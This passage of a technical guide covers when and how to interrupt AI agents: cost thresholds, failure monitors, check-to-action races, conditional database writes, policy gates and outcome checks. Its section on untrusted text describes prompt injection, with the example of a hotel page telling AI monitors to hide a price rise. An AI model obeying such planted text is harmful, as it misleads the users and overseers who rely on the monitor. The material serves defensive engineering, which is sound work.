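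In one published example, an agent crosses an open area by heading for a series of landmarks. The trip takes 600 steps if the agent must reach each landmark before choosing the next. If it can interrupt, it turns towards the next landmark as soon as switching is worth more than continuing. This cuts corners and shortens the trip to 474 steps. The shortest possible route takes 425.

The theorem rests on several assumptions:

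- The environment follows fixed probabilities, and the current state contains everything relevant to the future. A worker who steps into the aisle fits this assumption if the probabilities include such events.
- The agent knows the current state. A travel agent relying on a twenty-minute-old fare does not.
- Both values are correct. An agent that overrates every new flight will keep abandoning good ones.
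- Checking and switching are free, unless the rewards already include their cost.

The guarantee also holds only on average, so a single interruption can still turn out badly. An agent built on a language model rarely has reliable estimates of $Q^\mu$ and $V^\mu$, so it may get the comparison wrong even though the theorem shows it is the right one to make.

### The cost of switching

Switching usually costs something. The travel agent may need a new approval from the manager, and the cart has to brake and accelerate again. If a switch costs $c$, the agent should interrupt only when

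$$V^\mu(s) - c > Q^\mu(h,o)$$

Suppose continuing is worth 6 and switching subtracts 2 from the value of any alternative. An alternative worth 9 is worth 7 after the switch, so the agent should take it. An alternative worth 7.5 is worth only 5.5 after the switch, so the agent should continue, even though it would have switched without that deduction.

This comparison should include only the time and other resources the agent has yet to spend. If the agent has already spent 90 minutes comparing flights, those minutes don't count, because neither choice can recover them. But if changing the travel date means comparing flights again, the additional 90 minutes should count against switching.

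### How often to reconsider

Making the comparison also takes time. In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff studied this problem in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid on which an agent scores points by reaching holes that appear and disappear. They compared bold agents, which finished their current plan before considering a new one, with cautious agents, which reconsidered their plan at every opportunity.

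Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents spent much of their time confirming decisions that were still right. When the world changed quickly, cautious agents did better because they abandoned plans for holes that had disappeared and noticed new ones. The results also depended on how much information the agents had and how reliably their actions worked.

No single rate of reconsideration is therefore best for a whole task. The travel agent can be bold while it compares hotels for a trip next month, but should be cautious in the minutes between approval and purchase. A lightweight monitor makes this choice easier, since it can run continuously while the agent reconsiders only when something relevant changes. Tileworld is a simple game, however, and an agent that misses a hole loses only points. An agent about to make a payment it can't get refunded has a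 reason to reconsider even if its environment has been changing slowly.

### Acting on an uncertain alarm

An alarm may be wrong. Let $p$ be the probability that an interrupt is justified, given the alarm and everything else the agent knows. If the interrupt is needless, it has a net cost of $K$. If it is justified, it avoids a net loss of $L$. Interrupting is better on average when

$$pL - (1-p)K > 0$$

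Rearranging this gives the threshold:

$$p > \frac{K}{K+L}$$

Suppose the cart's scanner detects what may be a fallen box. Stopping takes 2 minutes, whether or not a box is there. Hitting a box leads to 42 minutes of cleaning up, so a justified stop saves 40. With $K = 2$ and $L = 40$, the threshold is 2/42, or about 5%. The cart should stop even if 19 out of 20 such alarms are probably false. For a possible person, $L$ is so large that the cart should stop at any credible sign.

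The probability $p$ depends on how common boxes are as well as on the detector's accuracy. Suppose one scan in 1,000 contains a box, and the detector finds 99% of boxes but also reports a box in 1% of empty scans. About 9% of its alarms are then correct, which is still enough to justify stopping. If it reports a box in 5% of empty scans, only about 2% of its alarms are correct, and the cart should wait for better evidence.

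The formula also assumes that the agent has to decide now. Checking again is often the best choice if it takes little effort and the agent has time. The travel agent doesn't have to estimate the probability that a fare has changed, because it can fetch the fare again before paying.

### When correct alarms lead to worse results

Interrupting can also fail to help, even when the alarm is right. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict when an agent would fail. When the predicted risk was high enough, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to its context.

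They measured two rates. The recovery rate $r$ is the share of failing runs that the intervention saves, and the disruption rate $d$ is the share of successful runs that it spoils. If a share $p$ of runs would fail without intervention, the success rate changes by $pr - (1-p)d$. Intervention therefore helps when

$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}$$

This has the same form as the alarm threshold, with spoiled runs as the harm and saved runs as the benefit. Here, however, $p$ is the failure rate over all tasks, not the probability that a particular alarm is correct.

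The predictor had an AUROC of 0.94, so it ranked a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one 94% of the time. Even so, intervention reduced MiniMax-M2.1's success rate on a set of research questions from 64% to, at best, 38.5%. A second model lost at least 2.3 percentage points, and a third gained nothing.

Intervention helped slightly on ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents usually failed. In a trial of 50 tasks, about 89% of runs failed without intervention. Intervening saved about 12% of the failing runs and spoiled about 56% of the successful ones. These rates give a threshold of 82%, the failure rate above which intervening helps. On the full set of 202 tasks, the best version with a statistically significant effect raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%.

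These agents were fairly weak, and the warnings only predicted failure. A message such as "the fare is now 468 euros" gives an agent more information to act on. The test is still useful for any interrupt, because a developer can run the same 50 tasks with and without the interrupt and count the runs it saves and spoils.

A predictor can also score well just by recognising hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) therefore compares successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task. If the task is too hard for the model, stopping early saves money but trying again won't help. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) recommends judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure, and comparing actions with the same number of attempts for each.

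### Testing robot alarms against doing nothing

With a simulated robot, researchers can replay the same moment with and without an interrupt. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) did this with two models that turn camera images and instructions into movements of a robot arm. They saved the full state of the simulation every few steps, then restarted it from these points 128,340 times. In some restarts the robot continued as before, while in others it first ran a fixed recovery routine in which it paused, released any object it was holding and pulled back.

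They called a point recoverable if a cautious estimate put the chance of success from there at 50% or more. For one model, only 14 of 66 failed attempts contained a recoverable point if the robot just continued. That number rose to 34 when the robot could choose between continuing and the recovery routine. But when the researchers weakened this model by adding noise to its movements, the routine did worse than continuing. In one test, 51 of 87 failed attempts had a recoverable point if the robot continued, and only 41 did if it used the routine. Whether an alarm comes in time therefore depends on what the robot does in response.

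Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues then calculated whether it is worth stopping the robot after an alarm and restarting the attempt. They set the cost of a reset at 1 and that of a typical successful attempt at 0.1. One monitor raised an alarm when the arm had made no progress for some time. It detected 88% of failures, on average at step 133 of 220, so each correct alarm saved 87 steps, worth about 0.09. A false alarm cost about 1.24, because the robot had to reset and begin a new attempt.

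With $K = 1.24$ and $L = 0.09$, the alarm threshold is about 93%. Only about 66% of this monitor's alarms were correct, because it also stopped 7.25% of the attempts that would have succeeded. Acting on its alarms raised the average cost of a completed task from 0.297 to about 0.381. Even a detector that identified every failure at the first step would have raised the average cost if it stopped more than 2.0–3.3% of the successful attempts.

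Across 15 combinations of monitor and test set, the usual measures of accuracy and timing favoured the monitor in 61 of 75 comparisons, but when measured by cost, none of the 15 was reliably better than never intervening. Some of the accuracy scores were also misleading. Every failed attempt ran until the time limit, so a score that only counted elapsed steps could separate failures from successes perfectly.

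Stopping saved so little because a failing robot in these tests only wasted time. If it could break something or hurt someone, $L$ would be much larger and the threshold much lower. The value of an alarm also depends on how often the robot fails. With a weakened model that failed more often, one type of monitor led to a lower total loss than never intervening in three of six tests. The recovery routine also involved a smaller loss than a full reset, but the researchers found no reliable benefit from it with the two stronger models.

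### Acting on a predicted risk

A monitor that waits until a condition fails may leave no time to prevent the harm. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that estimates the risk in advance. In the paper's example, a household agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Leaving the kitchen doesn't break the rule at first, but the risk of a violation grows the longer the agent stays away.

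ProbGuard works as follows:

1. Before deployment, the developer chooses a few true-or-false facts, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". Each combination of answers is a state.
2. The developer records runs of the agent, and ProbGuard counts how often each state follows another. If the agent turned the stove on in 31 of 184 cases, the probability of that change is about 17%. For household agents, ProbGuard adds 1 to the count for every change that is physically possible, so that a change missing from the recordings still has some probability.
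3. During a new run, ProbGuard identifies the current state and calculates $P_{\text{safe}}$, the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state.
4. If $P_{\text{safe}}$ is below a threshold $\theta$, ProbGuard stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

The predicted risk is $1 - P_{\text{safe}}$, so the costs imply a threshold on $P_{\text{safe}}$ of $\theta = L/(K+L)$. With $K = 2$ and $L = 40$, ProbGuard should intervene when the probability of remaining safe falls below about 95%.

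The researchers tested ProbGuard on a simulated household agent that ran on GPT-4o-mini:

| Response | $\theta$ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold prevented most of the unsafe runs but also most of the useful work. Warning the agent at the same threshold was a better compromise. The agent completed nearly as many tasks as it did under the most lenient stopping rule and had half as many unsafe runs. Still, one run in seven was unsafe, so a warning isn't enough where a single violation would be unacceptable.

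In tests with a simulated car, ProbGuard raised no false alarms at a threshold of 0.3. It warned up to 15.84 seconds before a violation, but less than a second before in three of the seven scenarios. At 0.7, it warned up to 38.66 seconds ahead, but it also raised an alarm in every safe test drive, so the longer warning time doesn't show that it predicted violations better.

With a threshold of 0.3, the monitor intervenes only when a violation is at least 70% likely. This makes sense only if a needless intervention is more than twice as bad as a missed violation, which is hard to defend when the violation is a collision. But the predicted risks were probably too rough for this calculation, since they came from only 30 recorded runs per scenario and formal guarantees of accuracy would have required at least 185.

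ProbGuard also doesn't update its probabilities during a run. If a warehouse changes its layout, the probabilities still reflect the old layout until someone records new runs. A predictive monitor therefore works best for dangers that have occurred before in similar conditions, while a rule such as "never pay more than the approved fare" still works when the change is new.

### Separate thresholds for stopping and resuming

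A single threshold can make an agent switch back and forth. Suppose the cart stops when an obstacle is less than 10 metres away and drives when it is farther. With a worker standing about 10 metres away, four scans measure 9.8, 10.3, 9.7 and 10.4 metres, so the cart stops, starts, stops and starts again.

Two thresholds prevent this. If the cart stops below 10 metres but resumes only above 12, it stops at the first reading and stays stopped. Engineers call this hysteresis. The gap between the thresholds must be larger than the noise in the readings. If the scanner can be wrong by 0.6 metres in either direction, two readings of the same distance can differ by 1.2 metres, so a gap of 2 metres is enough.

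The switching cost has a similar effect when an agent chooses between two plans. If the switching cost is 2, the agent leaves its plan only when the alternative is better by more than 2, and it returns only when the old plan is better than the new one by more than 2. Small price changes therefore don't make it switch back and forth between two hotels.

A wide gap can keep an agent stopped for too long. If the worker stays 11 metres away to unload a shelf, the cart waits until the worker leaves. The cart also needs a time limit, after which it looks for another route or asks for help.

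*The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (Modgil, 2026) describes a monitor that estimated a coding agent's "frustration" from its errors and raised an alarm whenever the estimate was above a single threshold of 0.7. The alarm was on most of the time. Together with two similar alarms, it fired on 39–83% of the actions in five recorded runs. Modgil first concluded that the agents showed no sign of recovery, but later published a correction explaining that the monitor could not register a recovery and that an error in the replays had kept the estimate from fading over time.

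Modgil's follow-up, *Bistable by Construction* (2026), finds that when the estimate does fade, the alarm's behavior depends on how quickly the agent acts. A score that halves every minute loses less than 2% between actions 1.5 seconds apart, so errors accumulate and the alarm stays on. The same score loses 97% between actions five minutes apart, so the alarm may never fire. Real agents in the study took a median of 1.53 seconds per action, which kept the alarm on.

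One alarm fired only when the score rose above the upper threshold, and could not fire again until the score had fallen. It went off between zero and three times per run. This removed the constant alarms but didn't show that the remaining ones came at useful moments.

### Disagreement about when to interrupt

To measure whether interrupts come at useful moments, researchers need to know when someone should have interrupted the agent. Modgil asked three trained people to mark these moments in a recording of a Claude agent fixing a bug in an astronomy program. For each of the 56 actions, they could mark that the agent should pause, consider alternatives or clarify what it didn't understand.

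The three people flagged 8, 6 and 15 of the 56 actions. No action was on all three lists, and only six were on two. Overall agreement was 0.047, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Modgil had already discarded a first attempt by one person, who had flagged 53 actions, and explained the task again.

Language models did no better as judges. GPT-5.4-mini never recommended an interrupt. GPT-5.4 and Claude did, but their recommendations rarely matched the marks of the one person Modgil used for comparison. Claude was also inconsistent, recommending considering alternatives 6 times in one run and 13 in another with the same settings.

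Three people and one recording are too few to show how much people disagree in general. The agent also eventually fixed the bug, so it isn't clear that any of the interrupts were necessary. But the result is a good reason not to train or test a monitor on one person's opinion of when to step in. A better test is to replay a run with and without the interrupt, as Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues did.

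This disagreement was about whether an agent was working well. People are much less likely to disagree about whether a fare of 468 euros exceeds the approved 412. Where possible, an interrupt should depend on a fact the harness can check.

### Fixed rules and model judgement

A fixed rule is the better choice when a developer can write the condition exactly, the harm is serious and little time remains. It gives the same result each time and, as AgentSpec showed, can take only milliseconds to check. But it applies even when its writer would have wanted an exception. A rule that cancels the trip whenever the client moves the meeting would cancel it even for a ten-minute delay.

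A language model can recognise that ten minutes don't matter, or that "Could we make it the week after?" makes the flight useless. But it can also miss a change that affects its work, as the low scores on Async-RBench suggest, or judge the same change differently the next time. The model should therefore be able to add an interrupt but not to cancel one that a safety rule requires. For example, if the cart's planner classifies the shape in the aisle as a shadow, the brake should still follow the scanner's rule.

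For less dangerous changes, the harness can combine a fixed rule with the model's judgment by choosing a cheap response first. Suppose a new email from the client may have moved the meeting, and a ticket for the wrong date would waste 400 euros. Holding the purchase while the model reads the email costs perhaps 1 euro, because the fare might rise. The threshold for holding is therefore 1/401, or about 0.25%, so a fixed rule can hold the purchase after every email from the client. Abandoning the flight and searching for a new date costs perhaps 50 euros, which raises the threshold to 50/450, or about 11%. The model then has to judge whether the email moves the meeting, and if the wording is unclear, the agent can ask the client before buying.

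## Digital state: readings that go out of date before the agent acts

Even if the harness holds a purchase until it has a fresh fare, the fare can change again before the order reaches the airline. Software can sometimes prevent this completely, because the program that stores the fare can check it and record the sale in one step. The travel agent can rely on this only if the seller's system supports it.

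### What stored records offer

Besides exact values, a database gives a monitor three things that the cart's scanner can't:

- A **version number** goes up each time a record changes. If two readings both show version 17, nothing in the record changed between them.
- A **change log** lists changes in order, so a monitor can find a fare that rose and fell again between two checks.
- An **atomic operation** combines several steps so that no other program can change the data between them.

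None of these guarantees that a reading is current. Travel sites often answer searches from a cache, a stored copy that saves querying the airline each time, so a search can return an exact fare that the airline withdrew an hour ago. A current record can also be wrong about the world, as with the jammed door lock, and its version number doesn't show the error.

The agent's context is a kind of cache too, and *CoAgent* (2026) notes that it can't refresh itself. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) presents Concord, a system that tracks what an agent has read and, when the source changes, invalidates the old reading, refreshes it or adds a note. The prototype detects only file changes made through one editing tool, and it doesn't revise plans or summaries based on the old reading. If the travel agent has written "this flight fits the budget" in its notes, refreshing the fare won't correct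 that sentence.

A version check can't detect this problem either. In an experiment in *S-Bus* (2026), one agent kept working from an old prompt but submitted its changes under the current version number, so the check passed. Yet agents with fresh information damaged the shared work more often, in 40.6% of cases compared with 29.1%. All the agents were editing the same item, and those with the same fresh view proposed redundant fixes. The paper describes this as an unsuitable use of its system, but the result still shows that fresh readings don't guarantee good decisions.

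### The check-to-action race

In a check-to-action race, an agent acts on a value that has changed since its last reading. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) defines the version with two agents by the order of events:

$$t_{\text{read}} < t_{\text{change}} < t_{\text{action}} \quad\text{and}\quad v_{\text{read}} \neq v_{\text{changed}}$$

Security researchers call a flaw of this kind time-of-check to time-of-use, or TOCTOU.

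If changes come at random, at an average rate of $\lambda$, the chance of at least one during a gap of length $g$ is:

$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda g}$$

For a fare that changes once an hour on average, this gives:

| Gap between check and order | What might cause it | Chance of a change |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | waiting for a person | 15% |
| 30 seconds | a long model call | 0.8% |
| 0.5 seconds | ordinary code sending the order | 0.014% |

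In the first example, the chance of a change during the manager's twenty minutes, before the agent acts, is 28%. Over 200 purchases, the chance of at least one such change is 81% if each has a 30-second gap and under 3% if each has a half-second gap.

The formula assumes that the timing of the change is independent of the timing of the purchase. An attacker who controls the web page can wait until the agent has read it and then change it, so the average rate of change is irrelevant. Even without an attacker, a harness that buys tickets on the hour will encounter more changes than the formula predicts if the airline updates its fares on the hour.

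### Buying only at version 17

Suppose the seller's database keeps a version number for each offer and accepts orders with conditions attached. The travel agent's purchase could then work like this:

1. The harness reads the offer and saves both the fare, 412 euros, and the version number, 17.
2. The manager approves the purchase of version 17.
3. The harness sends the order with the condition that the version is still 17.
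4. The database compares the versions and, in the same atomic operation, either records the sale or refuses it.

This is a conditional write. In the database language SQL, the last step might be:

```
UPDATE offers
SET status = 'sold'
WHERE id = 'LIS-11-MAY' AND version = 17;
```

If the fare has risen to 468 euros, the offer is at version 18 and the command changes no rows. The harness can then report to the agent that the purchase didn't happen. A longer wait for the manager makes it more likely that the command will be refused, but it can't lead to a purchase at the wrong fare.

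The last line could instead test the fare itself, with `AND fare <= 412`. The two conditions can give different results when something other than the fare changes. If the airline corrects the terminal number, the version goes up to 18 and the version condition blocks an acceptable purchase. The fare condition would allow that purchase, but it would also allow one after the airline made the ticket non-refundable, which the manager might have objected to.

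Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* with sixteen operations, such as restarting jobs, deleting files and granting access. In one case, an agent plans to release a data snapshot that has passed validation and is at version 17. A later audit note or failed validation would raise the version to 18, but only the failed validation would make the release unsafe.

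### Fresh checks, transactions and locks

Zheng and his co-authors ran these operations on PostgreSQL, a widely used database, and compared conditional writes with three other methods:

- A **fresh check** reads the record again just before acting, then sends an ordinary write with no condition.
- A **transaction** groups reads and writes. At the strictest setting, called serializable, the result has to be the same as if the transactions had run one after another. If the database can't ensure this, it cancels one, which then has to try again.
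- A **lock** makes other programs wait to change the record until the agent has finished with it.

In the first test, a second program made its change exactly in the gap between the check and the write, if there was one:

| Method | Unsafe writes | Harmless changes that blocked the write | Safe completions | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% | 0.22 ms |
| Fresh check | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% | 0.30 ms |
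| Write only if nothing in the database has changed | 0% | 100% | 29.0% | 0.13 ms |
| Write only if the record's version is the same | 0% | 80% | 38.1% | 0.10 ms |
| Write only if the safety condition holds | 0% | 0% | 74.4% | 0.19 ms |
| Serializable transaction | 0% | 0% | 74.4% | 0.68 ms |
| Lock, check, then write | 0% | 0% | 89.8% | 0.52 ms |

Five of the eleven scripted situations (45.5%) involved dangerous changes, and the fresh check stopped none of them. But when the other programs made their changes at random moments, at most 0.2% of attempts with the fresh check resulted in unsafe writes, compared with up to 66.0% without a check. A fresh check therefore protects well against randomly timed changes, but poorly against someone who controls the timing.

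Locking produced the most safe completions because the other program had to wait. Each lock lasted less than a millisecond in a typical trial, since the agent had already finished thinking. If the travel agent locked the offer during the manager's twenty minutes, nobody else could buy the seat. Airlines that let customers hold a seat set an expiry time, which makes the hold a lease.

A transaction covers only the database it runs in. When permission came from a separate system, Zheng et al. could revoke it after the check but before the write, and 9.1% of all writes were unsafe. The same problem can arise if the manager withdraws approval in an approval app while the harness is sending the order. The researchers suggest validating the permission as part of the write itself.

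The harness also has to record the version number itself instead of asking the model for it. One small model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different version number from the one it had seen in 43.7% of its proposals. In 14.7% of its decisions, the wrong number happened to match the new version and the database accepted a dangerous write. This never happened when the harness supplied the number.

### Conditions that miss something

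A conditional write enforces only the conditions in it. Zheng and colleagues added five dangers that their safety conditions didn't mention, such as an approval that expired after the agent had read it. The condition-based writes went through in all five cases. The version check caught three of the dangers, because those changes altered the record it checked. It missed the other two because the changes were in different tables. In one of these, a new job started to depend on a file the agent was about to delete, but the file's own record didn't change.

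Adding the condition "no job refers to this file" worked if the job had already registered. If the job was registering just as the deletion began, the deletion still went ahead in all 100 trials because the database checked an earlier version of the table. The researchers fixed this by making both programs lock the file's record first. Similarly, two travel-booking agents that share a department budget could each see 500 euros left and spend 412, unless both have to lock the budget before buying.

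When a write fails, the agent needs to know why. Zheng and his co-authors tested what small models did after the database had correctly refused a dangerous action:

| What the model learned | Tried the dangerous action again |
|---|---|
| The version has changed, plus a possibly outdated copy of the record | 48.2% |
| The version has changed, plus the current record | 26.6% |
| A required condition failed, plus the current record | 5.2% |
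| Which condition failed and the current value | 1.6% |

The database would refuse the repeated attempts too, but each one wastes time. When a system in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) rejects an agent's edit, it returns the file's current content and the differences from the agent's last reading. It also briefly reserves the file for that agent, so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's edits.

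These experiments used a fixed mix of harmful and harmless changes, and the models that made the proposals had at most 31 billion parameters. The share of blocked purchases in real use would depend on how often an airline makes harmless changes. In the test with random timing, the version check needlessly blocked 4.8% of attempts when the share of harmless changes was 10%, and 45.5% when it was 70%.

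### Gaps between tool calls

Many tools offer no conditional write. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) studied races in which something changes after one tool call reads it and before a second call relies on it. They examined the correct sequence of calls for each of 66 tasks from AgentDojo, a test environment with a simulated bank, chat service, travel agency and office. They judged 56 of the tasks to be open to such a race.

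Lilienthal and Hong tried three defences. The first used a language model to rewrite the user's request, for example by adding an instruction to check the state again just before acting. This reduced vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. They suspect the requests were too specific to leave much room for a different plan.

The second defence was a monitor that stopped the agent if its next call would complete a risky pair of calls. GPT-4o had labelled these pairs in advance from the tools' descriptions. The monitor detected only 25% of the vulnerable cases in the reference sequences and 14% in the agent's own plans. Descriptions alone are a poor guide because whether two calls form a race depends on the task. For example, reading a calendar before sending an email is risky if the email proposes a free slot, but not if it only thanks someone.

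The third defence fused a risky pair of calls into one tool, so that the model no longer ran between them. Together, the defences cut the average gap from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds and the share of runs with a vulnerability from 12% to 8%, or about three fewer runs across 66 tasks. The paper calls the fused tools atomic, but someone can still change the data in the remaining 0.08 seconds. Fusing also works only if ordinary code can determine the next step from the first result, which rules out steps such as interpreting a client's email.

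### What remains possible on a website

An agent that uses a website through a browser has even less control. The page can change at any time, and the browser has no standard way to say "click this button only if the price is still 412 euros". Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, studied what happens between the moment a browser agent reads a page, $c$, and the moment it uses it, $u$. They define a vulnerability by two conditions:

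$$s_c \neq s_u \quad\text{and}\quad \text{Bind}(a, s_c) \neq \text{Bind}(a, s_u)$$

Here $s$ is the state of the page and $\text{Bind}(a, s)$ is the element or value that action $a$ refers to in that state. A price rise beside the same "Buy" button counts as a relevant change because it alters what a click means, while a new background colour does not.

Their benchmark, DynWeb, has nine constructed pages and five cases on real websites. The changes are of three kinds:

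- The **layout** changes, for example when an advertisement appears where the agent is about to click.
- The **data** changes, as when a plane ticket rises from $500 to $700 after the user has set a limit of $600.
- Something **expires**, such as a one-time password.

All ten open-source agents tested failed every case in which data changed or expired. Seven also failed every case in which the layout changed. The other three passed the layout cases because they clicked a named page element instead of a position on the screen. This keeps an agent from clicking the wrong button, but it can still buy at the wrong price.

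Jiang and his co-authors built a defence and tested it on one of the agents. While the model plans, two functions built into the browser record changes to the page's content and layout. Immediately before the click, the harness checks this record. If there are any changes, the harness cancels the click and alerts the user. Otherwise, the click goes ahead. This works much like the page comparison in `wait_for`, but the result determines whether to act instead of when to stop waiting.

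Without the defence, the agent failed in all 14 cases, even when its instructions included a warning. With the defence, no failure occurred in ten runs of each case, and the checks added less than 0.05 seconds per step. But Jiang and colleagues counted only failures caused by a change, so an agent that never clicked would also have had a perfect score. Many pages change constantly for harmless reasons. They acknowledge that this can cause unnecessary pauses but don't measure how many.

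A gap of about 0.13 seconds remained between the last check and the click. In tests, an attacker who had estimated the agent's planning time at 10 to 15 seconds tried to hit this gap 1,000 times with each of two strategies, succeeding twice with one and three times with the other. If the planning time were spread evenly over that five-second range, the best possible success rate would be $0.13/5$, or 2.6%, so the gap was harder to hit than this simple model predicts. A success rate of 0.2–0.3% is low for a single purchase, but an attacker who can try thousands of times will probably succeed occasionally.

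This defence also detects only changes to the page. If the airline raises the fare on its server without refreshing the page, the record of changes is empty and the agent clicks. The travel agent can reduce this risk by rereading the total on the last page before payment. It could also pay with a single-use card number limited to 412 euros, so that the bank refuses a charge of 468. The limit has much the same effect as a conditional write, which the website does not offer.

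Browsers could eventually solve more of the problem themselves. Jiang and his co-authors propose one command that briefly freezes part of a page and another that clicks only if a stated condition still holds.

### Gates over database state

An agent can also be wrong about the current state without any race condition, either because it never looked or because it believed what a user told it. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) studied this in *Reason Less, Verify More*, using the airline tasks of $\tau^2$-bench, the successor to the customer-service test used for Agent-C. The tools in these tasks carry out any well-formed request, even if the airline's policy forbids it. In 78% of GPT-4o-mini's failures, the database ended up wrong but no tool had reported an error.

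The researchers added four gates, small programs that read the database before a tool writes to it. One gate looks up a reservation's fare class, booking time, insurance and flown segments, and rejects a cancellation if the policy doesn't allow it. The agent receives the reason and can try something else. With the gates, the success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers didn't repeat that test.

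In one task, the user gives false information to get a cancellation. Agents with the gates handled it correctly in all 16 runs, while those without them did so at most once in 16. The false information did not affect the gate because it took the facts from the database.

The gates also had clear weaknesses:

- Nearly all the benefit came from the cancellation gate, which was right all 161 times it blocked a call. The baggage gate was right in only 2 of 42 cases.
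- A blocked agent didn't always find a permitted solution. In one task it kept running into the same rejection and failed all five runs.
- If a gate crashes, the harness lets the call through, which treats "unknown" as permission.
- In a retail test, where the tools already enforced their own rules, the gates didn't help. The success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be chance.

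Reddy and colleagues also evaluated the gates on the same tasks they had used to select them, and the gates helped only on the airline tasks. A gate checks the current state of the database and then lets a separate tool write to it, so in a live booking system the reservation could still change between the check and the write.

### Checking what an action changed

A correct request can still have an unexpected result. In *Beyond Approved Actions*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that is allowed to change invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". The command is correct and the database reports success, but a hidden rule in the database also creates a notification that nobody approved.

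Their system, EffectMatch, compares the approved changes, $A$, with the changes that actually occurred, $E$:

$$\text{Outcome}(A,E)=\begin{cases}\text{exact} & \text{if the record of changes is complete and } E = A\\ \text{diverged} & \text{if the record is complete and } E \neq A\\ \text{indeterminate} & \text{if the record may be incomplete}\end{cases}$$

With a suitable database, EffectMatch runs the command inside a transaction without committing it. It collects all the changes, including those made by hidden rules, and compares them with the approved list. If they match, it commits the transaction. Otherwise, it undoes everything. Each approval is valid for one use and one state of the data, so it no longer applies if the company later blocks the invoice's vendor.

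In a comparison with EffectMatch on three database tasks, an AgentSpec rule blocked all nine commands that visibly wrote something unapproved. The AgentSpec rule checked only the command, so it allowed all 27 runs in which the command was correct but a hidden rule changed the result. EffectMatch rejected all 27. On twelve business tasks, EffectMatch accepted all 36 correct results and rejected all 117 wrong ones. On a set of small local tasks, it added about a millisecond per run.

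These perfect scores depend on favourable conditions. The researchers introduced the errors in data that EffectMatch monitored. Someone also has to specify the approved result in full, including, for a partial cancellation, which items to cancel, how much to refund and by what method. In a larger test of 206 tasks, the target came from a saved correct run, which a real application wouldn't have for a new request.

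The travel agent would get less protection, because it can't hold the airline's database open while it inspects the result. Zhang and colleagues tested a similar situation on the code-sharing site GitHub, where EffectMatch could only read the result afterwards. It detected all 40 incorrect titles and stopped the work that depended on them, but the titles stayed wrong. If the airline adds insurance that nobody approved, the harness can keep the agent from booking the hotel and car until someone has looked at the ticket, but removing the insurance requires a separate request to the airline.

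A crash can also leave correct work with no record that it is correct. In 90 runs, the researchers stopped the program after it had saved its work but before it had recorded that the work was correct. The steps that depended on that work then waited for someone to resolve the missing record, even though nothing was wrong. This delay is usually better than a mistake such as paying an invoice twice.

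### Untrusted text in monitored content

Gates and outcome checks work on database fields, but a monitor may also have to read emails, reviews or web pages. Anyone who can write that text can try to influence a language model that reads it, an attack called prompt injection. For example, a hotel's description might contain an instruction for AI systems to report that the price hasn't changed, which could make the monitor miss a real increase. The same method could cause so many false alarms that the user switches the monitor off.

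*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, traces this weakness to how language models process text. A user's instruction and the content of a web page reach the model as the same kind of token, so nothing in its design separates commands from information. The survey treats both TOCTOU studies as examples of a different weakness, where a system checks something once and trusts it indefinitely. A monitor can have both weaknesses if it accepts a statement from a web page and never checks it again.

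Typed fields reduce exposure to injected text. A typed field accepts only one kind of value, such as a number, a date or an item from a fixed list. If the harness reads the fare as a number and compares it using ordinary code, the hotel's sentence never reaches a model. Rashidi describes a system that applies this idea to messages between agents by converting each message into a fixed structure and discarding whatever doesn't fit. This reportedly made attacks much less successful without harming the agents' work.

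A typed field can still contain a false value. For example, a fare of 1 euro is a valid number, so the harness should also check that the value is plausible and comes from the seller's own system. A free-text field, such as "notes", would bring back the original problem if a model reads it.

Some conditions, such as whether a client's email moves the meeting, still require a model to read untrusted text. The harness can give this model no tools and accept only "moved", "not moved" or "unclear" as an answer. A malicious email could still produce the wrong answer, but it couldn't make the model buy a ticket or send a message. A wrong "not moved" is the dangerous error because it would let the purchase go through, so the harness can ask the employee to confirm the date before it pays for an expensive ticket.

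## Physical state: noisy sensors and the distance needed to stop

The cart can only estimate how far away the worker in the aisle is, and its estimate can be wrong for several reasons:

- **Noise:** Two readings of the same distance differ slightly. Averaging four independent scans halves the typical error, but the cart moves about half a metre while it collects them.
- **Delay:** A reading gives the worker's position at the time of the scan, and both the worker and the cart have moved since.
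- **Obstruction:** A pallet can hide the worker. An empty scan then means that the scanner found nobody, not that the aisle is clear.
- **Faults:** Dust covers the lens, a cable comes loose, or the scanner keeps sending an old scan.

A stored fare stays exact until someone changes it, whereas a measured distance loses accuracy at a rate the designer can calculate. Let $d$ be the measured distance, $\varepsilon$ the largest error in one reading and $\tau$ the age of the reading. The distance now is at least:

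$$d_{\text{now}} \ge d - \varepsilon - (v_{\text{cart}} + v_{\text{worker}})\,\tau$$

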